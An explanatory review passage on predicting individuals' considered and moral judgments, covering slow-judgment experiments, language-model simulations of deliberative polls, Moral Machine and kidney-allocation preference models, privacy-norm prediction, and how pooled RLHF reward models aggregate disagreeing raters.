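| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

With all the training data, the regression's squared error was 29% lower on the Fermi questions and 10% lower on the political statements than the error from always predicting 50%. All of this improvement came from knowing how people in general respond to each question. No method that used the person's identity did better. Of the four assumptions about shared structure, the strongest and least plausible, that all people are alike, gave the best predictions.

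Matrix factorisation did almost as well, and slightly better on Fermi questions when slow judgments were scarce. This is weak evidence that it learned how individuals differ. Five or fewer slow answers provide little data to move a person's vector away from zero, so most of the model's accuracy probably came from the average answer to each question. The neural method, which the team had expected to do well, barely beat always predicting 50% on the Fermi questions.

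These results don't show that people think alike, because the data were too sparse to reveal differences. In the joke study, weighting people by similarity did better than the plain average only after about 15 jokes, and everyone had rated the same jokes. If the Fermi questions had been handed out evenly, two people who had each answered ten would have shared a question only about one time in 24.

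Quick judgments made up for much of the missing data when only 3% of the slow judgments were left in training. The regression's error on Fermi questions rose from 0.098 to 0.114, so it kept about 60% of its advantage over always predicting 50%. On political statements it kept about 70%. However, the quick judgments may have helped this much only because the slow ones were so similar to them.

### Three problems with the data

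This similarity is the first of three problems Evans and colleagues identified. Participants often began at 50% and became more confident with time, while those who were confident at the start seldom changed their answers. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the team had hoped. Participants didn't have to use the full time, so a "slow" judgment might take less than 30 seconds.

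Another of the team's baselines shows that the extra time achieved little. It predicted that everyone would give the correct answer with complete confidence, and its error was 0.216 on the Fermi questions and 0.242 on the political statements. These figures are also the squared errors of the participants' slow answers, measured against the truth. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so people judged political statements barely better than that, even after up to eight minutes with a search engine.

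The pilot had shown a similar problem. Accuracy on political statements rose from 56% for the quickest judgments to 65% for the slowest, but the squared error tended to get worse because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. On the Fermi questions, accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. Whether judgments improve with thought matters for the alignment proposal as well as for the experiment, since acting on considered judgments is worthwhile only if they are better than quick ones. The team's remedy was to choose tasks that take more thought and research, and in which each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer.

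The researchers also could not distinguish differences between participants from noise. When they ranked participants by accuracy on half of the data and checked the ranking on the other half, they could not rule out that the best two thirds were equally skilled. They recommended collecting many more answers per person and adding practice questions. The answers contained little information because most were near-certain or close to 50%. A score on a longer scale or a written review would reveal more about the person but would be harder to predict.

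The third problem was that the models could not use the text of the questions. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the team's language models overfitted. A question nobody has answered poses the same cold start problem as a new film, and an AI system choosing between new actions would face this problem constantly. Evans and colleagues suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with quick judgments, or finding tasks better suited to language models pretrained on other text.

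### Questions of fact and questions of value

The experiment failed to find stable differences between people when it had only a few answers from each person, all to questions with a correct answer. It did not test whether one can predict considered judgments about what is good or important.

Fermi questions and fact-checks have correct answers, so thinking longer should bring people closer to the truth and therefore to each other. The remaining differences will mostly reflect what people know. On a moral question like euthanasia, two people can think for a week and still disagree, which may leave more stable differences for collaborative filtering to use. But someone's first reaction to such a question might be a poor guide to their considered view, and there is no answer key to show whether the extra thought helped.

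Evans and colleagues chose factual questions partly because an answer key allows extra experiments, but they were interested in judgments that depend on preferences. They tried a third task, in which researchers rated machine learning papers by how useful each was for their own work. Too few volunteers took part for the team to use the data.

### Simulating deliberation with language models

Language models have since eased the third problem because they can respond to questions nobody has answered. Researchers have used data from deliberative polls to test whether the models can also predict how opinions change with thought. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. The second round of answers provides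 a large collection of considered judgments on political questions.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used America in One Room, a deliberative poll of 526 American voters in 2019. They gave five language models 13 facts about each participant, such as party, age and income, and had the models answer as that person before and after reading a briefing. Three of the models simulated only 100 of the participants. On questions about the opposing party, the real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile by 0.50 points, DeepSeek V3's hardly changed, and the other three models' became less hostile by 1.04 to 1.42 points.

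The comparison is not quite fair, because the real participants had also talked to each other. But a control experiment suggests a more serious problem. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with irrelevant encyclopedia articles, on subjects such as pasta and chess, the simulated voters' hostility still fell by 0.75 in both models they tested. That is over three times the change that deliberation produced in the real voters.

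Newer models have the same problem. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built 498 simulated participants from the records of a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing them was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the material and 59.2% after three days of discussion. Initial simulated support ranged from 29% to 89% across six models, including two from the GPT-6 series. After simulated debates, a majority opposed finishing the reactors in every model. The results were similar when the simulated participants could not see each other's arguments.

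Telling each simulated participant the real person's first answer brought the simulated final shares closer to the real ones, mostly because the models kept the side they were given. Repeating first answers is a reasonable way to predict a total that barely moved, but it cannot identify who changed their mind, and people may have switched in both directions without affecting the total. Jang and colleagues could not check this because the organisers released individual answers only from the first survey.

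*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used considered opinions as a standard for judging chatbots' influence on people. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six chatbots, either about policies from four earlier deliberative polls or, in a control group, about travel. Across 65 proposals, the average opinions of people who discussed policy tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls. The control group showed no such tendency. But deliberation in the polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and the chatbot conversations did not. Two methods can therefore shift average opinion in the same direction while changing different people's opinions.

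These studies compare averages or shares for groups, whereas Christiano's proposal depends on predicting what a particular person would conclude. A closer test could use the public data from America in One Room, which include participants' answers before and after the event. Wali and Tayyab found 72 usable questions in the data, seven of them about abstract values. One could hide some of the later answers, predict them from the same person's earlier answers and from everyone else's answers, and check whether knowing who was answering improved the predictions. This would not test snap judgments, because a survey answer takes longer than a 15-second guess, but it would provide many more answers per person than the median of five in 2018.

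## Moral dilemmas and privacy settings: estimating one person's norms from many people's choices

Questions about whom a driverless car should save or whether a smart speaker may share a recording have no answer key, unlike Fermi questions. They concern norms, which are rules for what someone should or may do.

The Moral Machine, a website run by researchers at MIT, collected answers to dilemmas about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. In one, staying on course kills three elderly pedestrians crossing against the light, and swerving kills the passengers, a child and two adults. By October 2017, more than 3 million people in over 180 countries had given more than 30 million answers. However, a session has only 13 dilemmas, and the site combines twenty types of character at random. Two visitors seldom see the same dilemma, so methods that compare people's ratings of shared items have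 very little data to use.

### From dilemmas to weights

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, solved this problem by describing every outcome with the same 18 abstract features. An elderly woman, for example, counts as both elderly and female. Each person has a weight for each feature, which represents how much it matters to them. The value of an outcome, u, is the sum of the features of everyone it saves, each multiplied by the person's weight for it. The probability that the person chooses to swerve is then

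P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(swerve) − u(stay))))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, except that the scores come from features. Once the model has estimated a person's 18 weights, it can therefore predict their choice in a dilemma that nobody has faced. Thirteen choices are too few to estimate those weights reliably from that person's data alone.

So the model also assumes that each person belongs to a group, such as a country, and that the members' weights follow a normal distribution around the group's average. The model is hierarchical because it has one level for individuals and another for the group, and it estimates both at once. It is Bayesian because it uses the group's distribution as a starting expectation about each member, then updates that expectation with the member's answers. This pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average, an effect called partial pooling.

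Suppose that in some dilemmas the car can save either a child or an otherwise similar adult, so that only the weight on youth, w, matters. In the group, this weight has an average of 1, which gives a 73% chance of saving the child, and a variance of 1. Ana has faced three of these dilemmas and saved the child once. Ben has faced thirty and saved the child ten times. The most probable weight for either of them is the one that satisfies

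(times they saved the child) − (number of dilemmas) × P(w) = (w − group average) / variance

where P(w) is the chance of saving the child given w. The left side is the gap between the person's answers and what w predicts, and the right side is the pull of the group.

| | Dilemmas faced | Weight from own answers alone | Weight with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | −0.69 (saves the child 33% of the time) | 0.29 (57%) |
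| Ben | 30 | −0.69 (33%) | −0.48 (38%) |

The estimate for Ana moves 58% of the way to the group's average, and the estimate for Ben moves only 13%. The model predicts that Ana will usually save the child, although she has usually done the opposite, because her three answers are weak evidence that she differs from the group.

The model also learns which weights are correlated. Kim and colleagues expect, for example, a culture that highly values infants to also highly value pregnant women. Suppose the weights on youth and pregnancy have a correlation of 0.8 in Ana's group, and both have the same average and variance. Ana's answers have lowered her weight on youth by 0.71, so the model lowers her weight on pregnancy by 0.57, even if she has never faced a dilemma with a pregnant woman. Ana's liking for comedies could not predict her rating of a war film because there was no such assumption connecting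 the two.

### Predicting the last five answers

To test the model, Kim and colleagues used the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 randomly selected visitors. They drew samples of between 4 and 128 people, treated each sample as one group, fitted the model to eight answers per person and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- the same weights for everyone, on the characters themselves
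- the same weights for everyone, on the abstract features
- separate weights for each person, with nothing learned from other people

Kim and colleagues charted the accuracies without stating the percentages. Accuracy rose with the number of people for every model except the last, which does not use other people's answers. The researchers attribute their model's advantage over the second model to its individual weights, and its advantage over the third to its use of the group.

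Knowing who was answering therefore improved predictions after only eight answers, but had not helped in the experiment with slow judgments. One possible reason is that moral disagreements are more consistent than differences in what people know. Another is that every Moral Machine answer helps estimate the same 18 weights, while matrix factorisation had to estimate the position of each Fermi question from fewer than three people. But the eight answers and the five they were used to predict came from the same visitor's first 13 dilemmas, usually in a single sitting. A passing mood could have influenced both and would then have looked like a stable difference between people.

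Kim and colleagues also checked the model against response times, which it had not been fitted to. Among 1,727 American visitors, people answered faster when the model gave one option a high probability. This suggests that the weights contain some information about how hard a dilemma was for the person.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) fitted a separate model to each of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors. Each visitor had made about 14 comparisons, fewer than the 23 weights in each model. The paper aimed to average these weights into one model that could decide on society's behalf, so errors in individual models mattered less if they cancelled out. In a simulation with 10 features and 20 voters, the fitted models led to the right collective choice 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100.

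An error in Ana's weights may average out over a million people, but it still affects any prediction about Ana. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models, and point to Kim and colleagues' shared distribution as a remedy. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead fits one model per country, which gives each model plenty of data but treats everyone in a country as alike.

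### Privacy settings and the cost of asking

Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, argue that asking a smart speaker's owner about every kind of data it might share doesn't work, because constant questions annoy people, who then accept the default without thinking. In their example, someone in a hurry asks an assistant about the weather, the weather app requests access to their contacts, and they say yes against their real preference. The paper cites a study of cookie banners in which people ignored the banner 70% of the time and clicked on it for privacy reasons only 10% of the time.

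They propose predicting most settings from users with similar known preferences, and turning clear predictions into norms that the device follows. A strongly negative prediction becomes a prohibition, and a prediction near neutral produces no norm. The device would still ask about sensitive matters. They hope that people who face fewer questions will think more carefully about each one.

However, this argument also casts doubt on the data the method would use. If most users have accepted the default, similar users' settings will mostly be defaults, and so will the predictions based on them.

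The first test avoided this problem by using survey data. *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which 1,737 people rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it would be for a smart assistant to share their data. The survey had 825 questions, covering 15 types of data, such as emails and banking details, and various recipients and conditions. Each person answered about 170 of them, so the table was about 21% full, compared with 1.2% for Netflix's.

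The method is a simple version of nearest neighbours:

1. To predict a person's answer to a question, find everyone who answered it and shares at least five other known answers with them.
2. For each of these people, add up the differences between their answers and the target person's on the questions they share.
3. Keep everyone whose total is zero. If there are fewer than five such people, add the next closest until there are five.
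4. Predict the average of these people's answers.

The researchers tested this on 347 people, with about 71 known answers each. The predictions were off by 0.60 points on average. Using the average answer of all participants gave an error of 1.04, and guessing at random gave 1.61. People who give nearly the same answer to everything are easy to predict, so the researchers also tested the method on the 100 people whose answers varied most. Its error rose to 0.75, while the error from using the average answer rose to 1.29.

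Some of this advantage may come from differences in how strict people are overall. The average answer is a poor prediction for someone who finds all data sharing less acceptable than most people do, and a correction for their general strictness, like the person's offset in the Netflix model, might fix much of the error. The team did not test such a correction. Their similarity measure also has a flaw. It adds up differences instead of averaging them, so it favours people who answered few of the same questions as the target person, and whose similarity is therefore the least certain.

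The method was better at identifying which of its predictions were unreliable. The error tended to be smaller when the similar users agreed more with each other, and a confidence measure based on their agreement had a correlation of −0.67 with the size of the error. A device could use this measure to decide when to ask the user.

Serramia and colleagues then asked 47 new participants, who had each answered 32 questions, to rate three norms predicted for them and three with random outcomes, without telling them which were which. The predicted norms got higher ratings, but their average closed only 24% of the gap between the random norms' average and a perfect score. The researchers note that even norms based on a person's actual preferences would be unlikely to get a perfect score. They did not include norms based on the average user, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice the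 benefit of personalisation.

### The same question on different days

Both cases treat a person's answers as evidence of something that lasts at least until the next prediction. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same moral questions repeatedly. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They could take part in up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeats.

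In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, almost everyone agreed on three of the repeated comparisons, and each person gave their usual answer over 99% of the time. The other three comparisons divided people, and participants departed from their usual answers to these 12% to 14% of the time on average. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to each of the six comparisons. The average and spread that Boerstler and colleagues report for one of the divisive comparisons imply that two answers from the same person would differ about one time in five.

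Other studies found similar rates. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier research in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others. Those questions are closer to the Moral Machine's. All the kidney studies used members of the public with no stake in the outcome, and doctors or patients might be more consistent.

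Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. They were also less consistent when the weights estimated from all their answers gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests they were wavering over close calls.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This gap understates how consistent people are, because each single-session model used only about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people used all of a person's sessions and so contained less noise. A fairer comparison is with simulated participants who followed one fixed rule, whose single-session models agreed 89% of the time. By that standard, real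 people fell about nine points short of perfect consistency.

### What changed answers do to an estimate

Changing one answer shifts a person's estimate more when they have given few answers. If Ana had saved the child in one more of her three dilemmas, her estimated chance of saving a child would be 71% instead of 57%. If Ben had done so in one more of his thirty, his would rise only from 38% to 41%. If each answer has a 14% chance of being untypical, there is more than a one in three chance that Ana gave at least one untypical answer.

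As with film ratings, inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be. If someone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, even a model that always predicts that answer will be right only 86% of the time. Keswani and colleagues found that prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable.

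Asking better questions helps only partly. Easy comparisons reveal little about a person's weights because nearly everyone answers them the same way. Close calls are the most informative, but people also waver most on them. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) examines methods that choose each question based on the person's earlier answers. It concludes that how well these methods work depends on how much those answers vary and on what the model assumes about moral preferences.

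A model may be able to average over this inconsistency. Kim and colleagues' formula already allows for some of it by giving a person a 50% chance of choosing either outcome when the two have equal value. If a person's answers change at random, collecting more of them on different days will bring the estimated weights closer to that person's stable ones. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. Boerstler and colleagues object that averaging across people is inappropriate for a tool meant to reflect one person's morals, and can dilute minority views. Partial pooling has a milder version of the same problem, because it should rely more on the group when a person's answers are noisier.

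Averaging also assumes that the person has not changed their mind. If Ana gives a patient's waiting time a weight of 2 in the first week and 0 in the second, the average of 1 is wrong for both weeks. Keswani and colleagues found signs of such change. Models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, whereas random slips alone would reduce agreement equally at any distance. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, and they may have settled on a principle or grown tired. A model should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but choices alone don't show which one occurred.

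More data will not help if the model has the wrong form. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they would allocate kidneys. Four changed their opinions during the interview and six were unsure of their judgments. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A model that adds the same weight for each dependent would always favour a patient with three over an otherwise identical patient with one.

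Participants in the interviews also gave different reasons for counting waiting time. Some thought a long wait made the transplant more urgent, and others thought it fair to serve people in order. The same weight could be correct for both groups, but it would not show that they might disagree about a patient who has waited seven years and is in no immediate danger.

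## Reward models that merge all raters into one

The kidney and driverless-car models recorded who gave each answer, but an ordinary reward model doesn't. Liu and colleagues describe how developers often build one by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that outputs a single number, then fitting the model to people's comparisons. Its score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it is the same whoever is asking. For someone who has never rated anything, the model's prediction is the raters' pooled opinion.

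Researchers often describe this pooled opinion as an average. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) write in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that traditional RLHF methods "simply average over" people's differences. But averaging people's choices can rank answers in the opposite order from averaging how much people benefit.

### Choices and benefits

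Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A and nothing from B, while 40% gain nothing from A and 10 units from B. If everyone picks the answer that benefits them more, A wins 60% of comparisons. The best-fitting reward model scores A higher than B by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. A language model trained on these scores will learn to favour A, even though the average benefit is 0.6 from A and 4 from B.

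The model also gives everyone a 60% chance of preferring A. That matches the share of people who prefer A, but it is wrong for each individual, because the majority always prefer A and the minority never do.

Comparisons alone can't show which answer has the higher average benefit. If 60% of people gained 10 from A and 40% gained 1 from B, A would again win 60% of comparisons, but its average benefit would be 6 against B's 0.4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general version of this point. For any method that learns from anonymous comparisons, there is some population whose answers it will fail to rank by average benefit, even with unlimited data. (Average benefit is itself a contestable standard, because it assumes that 10 for one person is really ten times as much as 1 for another.)

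Comparisons contain some information about strength of preference if people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using each answer's benefit to them as its score. In the original example, the majority would then pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority would almost always pick B. A's share of all comparisons would fall to 44%, and B would win. However, the probability of choosing an answer levels off as its benefit grows. Someone who gains 3 from an answer already picks it 95% of the time, so a gain of 10 barely raises that rate. If the majority gained 3 from A instead of 1, A would win 57% of comparisons, even though its average benefit would be 1.8 and B's would be 4.

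### Why pooling produces a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the model, such as who the rater was or what instructions they had. They proved that when there is hidden context, a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer.

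The proof assumes unlimited data, in which every pair of answers appears equally often, and a model that can give each answer any score. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Fitting adjusts each answer's score until the number of wins the model predicts for it matches the number in the data. If the prediction were too low, a higher score would fit the data better.
2. A higher-scoring answer has a better predicted chance against every rival, so its predicted total of wins is also higher.
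3. Because predicted and actual totals match, the order of the scores is the order of the actual totals. When every pair appears equally often, this is the order of the Borda counts.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
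| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled model ranks B first, although a majority prefer A to each of the others. It also predicts that only 42% of people would choose A over B, when 60% do, because no set of three scores can reproduce all of these percentages.

B comes first only because it beats C. If the data contained only A and B, A would come first. The ranking therefore depends on which answers developers include and how often each appears. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts the choice of answers shown to raters as part of "ballot design".

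Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, tested how much this matters with 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of people valued each option, then calculated Borda counts while varying how often the options appeared. This could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". When the options appeared equally often, the third had the highest Borda count, although it was not the first choice of Republicans, Democrats or those who leaned to neither party.

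Borda counts also give raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who prefer A claimed to like C better than B, B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%.

Another way to calculate a Borda count is to average an answer's percentile in each person's ranking. This takes into account how many other answers each person ranks below it, but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developers ask customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer to read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which is a serious loss for students who need the money. But ignoring the strength of preferences can also be useful, since a system that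 catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A pooled model can even favour an answer that nobody likes much. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, a third of people gain 4 from long summaries and 1 from medium ones, a third gain 4 from short summaries and 1 from medium ones, and the rest gain 1 from medium summaries only. The average gain is 1.33 for long summaries, 1.33 for short ones and 1 for medium ones. But if people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, medium summaries beat each of the others 50.3% of the time, so the pooled model ranks them first.

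### Giving each answer a range of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the scores of answer a follow a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the answer.

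The researchers tested this on a data set in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. They did not tell the model which half a comparison came from. When they fitted the model to the helpfulness comparisons alone, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness comparisons alone and 53% for the combined data. The method had therefore detected that the combined data lacked important information.

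They also tried using the estimated range to make the model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model fitted to the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its range cut this to 20.3% in one version of the method and 13.4% in the other. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer for harmless prompts fell from 68.2% to about 66%. Without this adjustment, both versions favoured harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did.

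In a talk about the work, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described detecting hidden context as the method's main use. A high variance is a reason for developers to look at their data more closely. It doesn't identify who holds which view or prove that people disagree, because raters who waver also increase the variance. The estimate also relies on assumptions about the shape of the distributions. Very different populations can produce the same set of anonymous comparisons.

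### How large the loss can be

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average benefit a method can lose by learning from comparisons. Their measure, distortion, is the highest possible average benefit divided by the average benefit the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 5 means that people could end up with only a fifth of the average benefit they could have had.

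They measure each person's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a constant, β. The larger β is, the less people waver. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. For pooled learning without a penalty for drifting from the original language model, distortion can never exceed the square of this number.

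| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for pooled learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

Some loss is unavoidable because the choices of a small group with a lot at stake can cancel out those of a large group with little at stake. Let β be 5, and suppose that 20% of people gain 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other, while the remaining 80% gain 0.1 from every answer except the special one. The minority almost always choose the special answer, and the majority choose it 38% of the time because the difference matters so little to them. Overall, the special answer is chosen in 50% of its comparisons, and every other pair of answers is also tied. The special answer has an average benefit of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others,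 but no method can identify it from the comparisons.

Pooled learning does worse than this unavoidable minimum. As β grows, its distortion can reach at least about β, or twice the minimum. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model can make distortion grow exponentially with β. For example, suppose that nearly all comparisons involving answers a and b are against c, which most people love but the original model almost never gives. The penalty prevents training from making c common, which leaves a and b as the available options. Most people gain a little from a and nothing from b, while a tiny minority gain a lot from b. Both answers usually lose to c, but the minority's votes can give b slightly more wins than a. The pooled model then scores b higher, and the trained model gives it to nearly everyone.

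This example requires the answers people compare to be very different from those the original model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the loss can be that large when the two match. These results all describe worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit real systems lose.

Combining comparisons differently can reduce the loss of average benefit. Nash learning from human feedback chooses a mixture of answers that, on average, wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mixture the penalty allows. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the best possible guarantee for any population, with or without the penalty. It still gives everyone the same mixture, so it doesn't help predict what a particular person prefers.

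The results also apply to chatbot leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), which ranks models by fitting one set of Bradley-Terry scores to votes from all its visitors. The top-ranked model may not be the most useful on average.

### Three explanations for a tie

Raters can split 50–50 between two answers for different reasons. Half may always choose A and half always B. They may all be undecided and choose differently from one day to the next. Or they may all think neither answer is better and pick one only because they have to. Anonymous comparisons look the same in each case, but other questions can distinguish them.

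| | Share choosing A | Same person agrees with themselves when asked twice | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed camps | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that a system should personalise its answers if people form camps, average out the noise if they waver, and ask for more information or refrain from choosing if they have no preference. No statistical test on anonymous comparisons can reliably determine which of these responses is right.

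An uneven split is also ambiguous. If A wins 70% of comparisons, 70% of people may always choose it, or everyone may choose it 70% of the time. In the first case, a personalised model could in principle predict every choice. In the second, no model could be right more than 70% of the time.

Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by average benefit without information about who made each comparison. This holds when there are at least two answers and two types of people, and people's choice probabilities vary smoothly with their benefits. They also proved that methods that choose the parameters that best fit the data can't consistently estimate, from anonymous comparisons, how much the difference in benefit between two answers varies across people. Most methods in practical use choose parameters this way. Collecting more anonymous comparisons does not solve either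 problem.

### What repeat questions can identify

Shirali and colleagues showed that developers can estimate the missing variance without knowing raters' names, ages or politics, as long as they have pairs of comparisons by the same person. They take the share of people who choose A both times and subtract the square of the share who choose A in a single comparison. If half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B, the result is 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25. If every rater chooses at random each time, it is 0.25 − 0.5² = 0. Dividing the result by a term that depends on the steepness of the choice formula gives a variance of benefits.

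Saravanan and colleagues derived a simpler test that does not require the Bradley-Terry formula. It subtracts how often one person disagrees with themselves from how often two different people disagree. The remainder is due to lasting differences between people. For example, on one of the divisive kidney comparisons, two answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time. If people were split evenly on it, two different people would disagree 50% of the time, and about 30 percentage points of that would come from lasting differences.

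The test assumes that only a person's stable opinion links their first and second answers. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make the camps look more fixed than they are.

Asking raters the same question again can't distinguish people who waver from people with no preference, since both answer inconsistently. Letting raters abstain can, but it can't distinguish people who waver from fixed camps that disagree. Saravanan and colleagues proved that using both methods identifies the average preference, the amount of lasting disagreement and the share of responses that are neither A nor B. In their simulations, only the combination reliably identified the right response to disagreement. The simulated data came from the model behind the proofs, so the simulations don't show how real raters would behave. An abstention can mean a tie, a refusal or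 a feeling that the answers can't be compared, and these might call for different responses.

Developers can also ask raters to rank three answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) argue that learning about hidden differences between raters requires preferences among three answers, not just pairs. Suppose half of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair is then tied, as it would be if people ranked the answers at random. But with two camps nobody ranks B first, while with random rankings a third of people do. One ranking per person is enough to see this difference, because it links several comparisons by the same person. But it can't show whether there are two camps or each person switches at random between the two opposite rankings.

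Ranking answers by average benefit requires more repetition when the averages are close. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, proved that with a suitable estimator, the number of times each person must repeat a comparison grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two averages. Halving the gap therefore adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas averaging people's individually estimated benefits can require four times as many. Existing data sets have too few repeats for either method. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena's data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per person, and those votes were not necessarily about the same pair of models.

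If developers know each rater's type and have every type judge every pair, they can learn the average benefit from unanimous judgments alone. Suppose two types are equally common, and one gains 1 from A while the other gains 4 from B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both types choose B about 20 times as often as both choose A. That ratio is e³, where 3 is the difference between the two gains. But the types agree only 28% of the time, so the method discards most of the data. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, no method that trains a language model directly on comparisons can use the other judgments and still be sure of finding the best model. Developers who have enough data for each type can avoid this waste by fitting a separate reward model to each and averaging the scores.

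### When merging raters works well

When there are few judgments per person, pooling them greatly reduces chance error. Suppose that 1,000 people each compare ten pairs of long and short answers, and that they choose the long answer about half the time overall. An estimate of one person's preference from their ten choices will typically be off by 16 percentage points due to chance. The pooled estimate uses 10,000 choices, so chance error in the group's average is about half a point. If individuals typically differ from that average by 5 points, the pooled estimate predicts one person's preference much better than their own ten choices do. But if half the people choose the long answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, the pooled estimate is off by 40 points for everyone.

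A pooled ranking can be right even when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it matches the ranking by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution's shape meets a mild condition. The two rankings can differ when people disagree more about some answers than others, or when the same people deviate in a consistent pattern, as with the Pell Grant.

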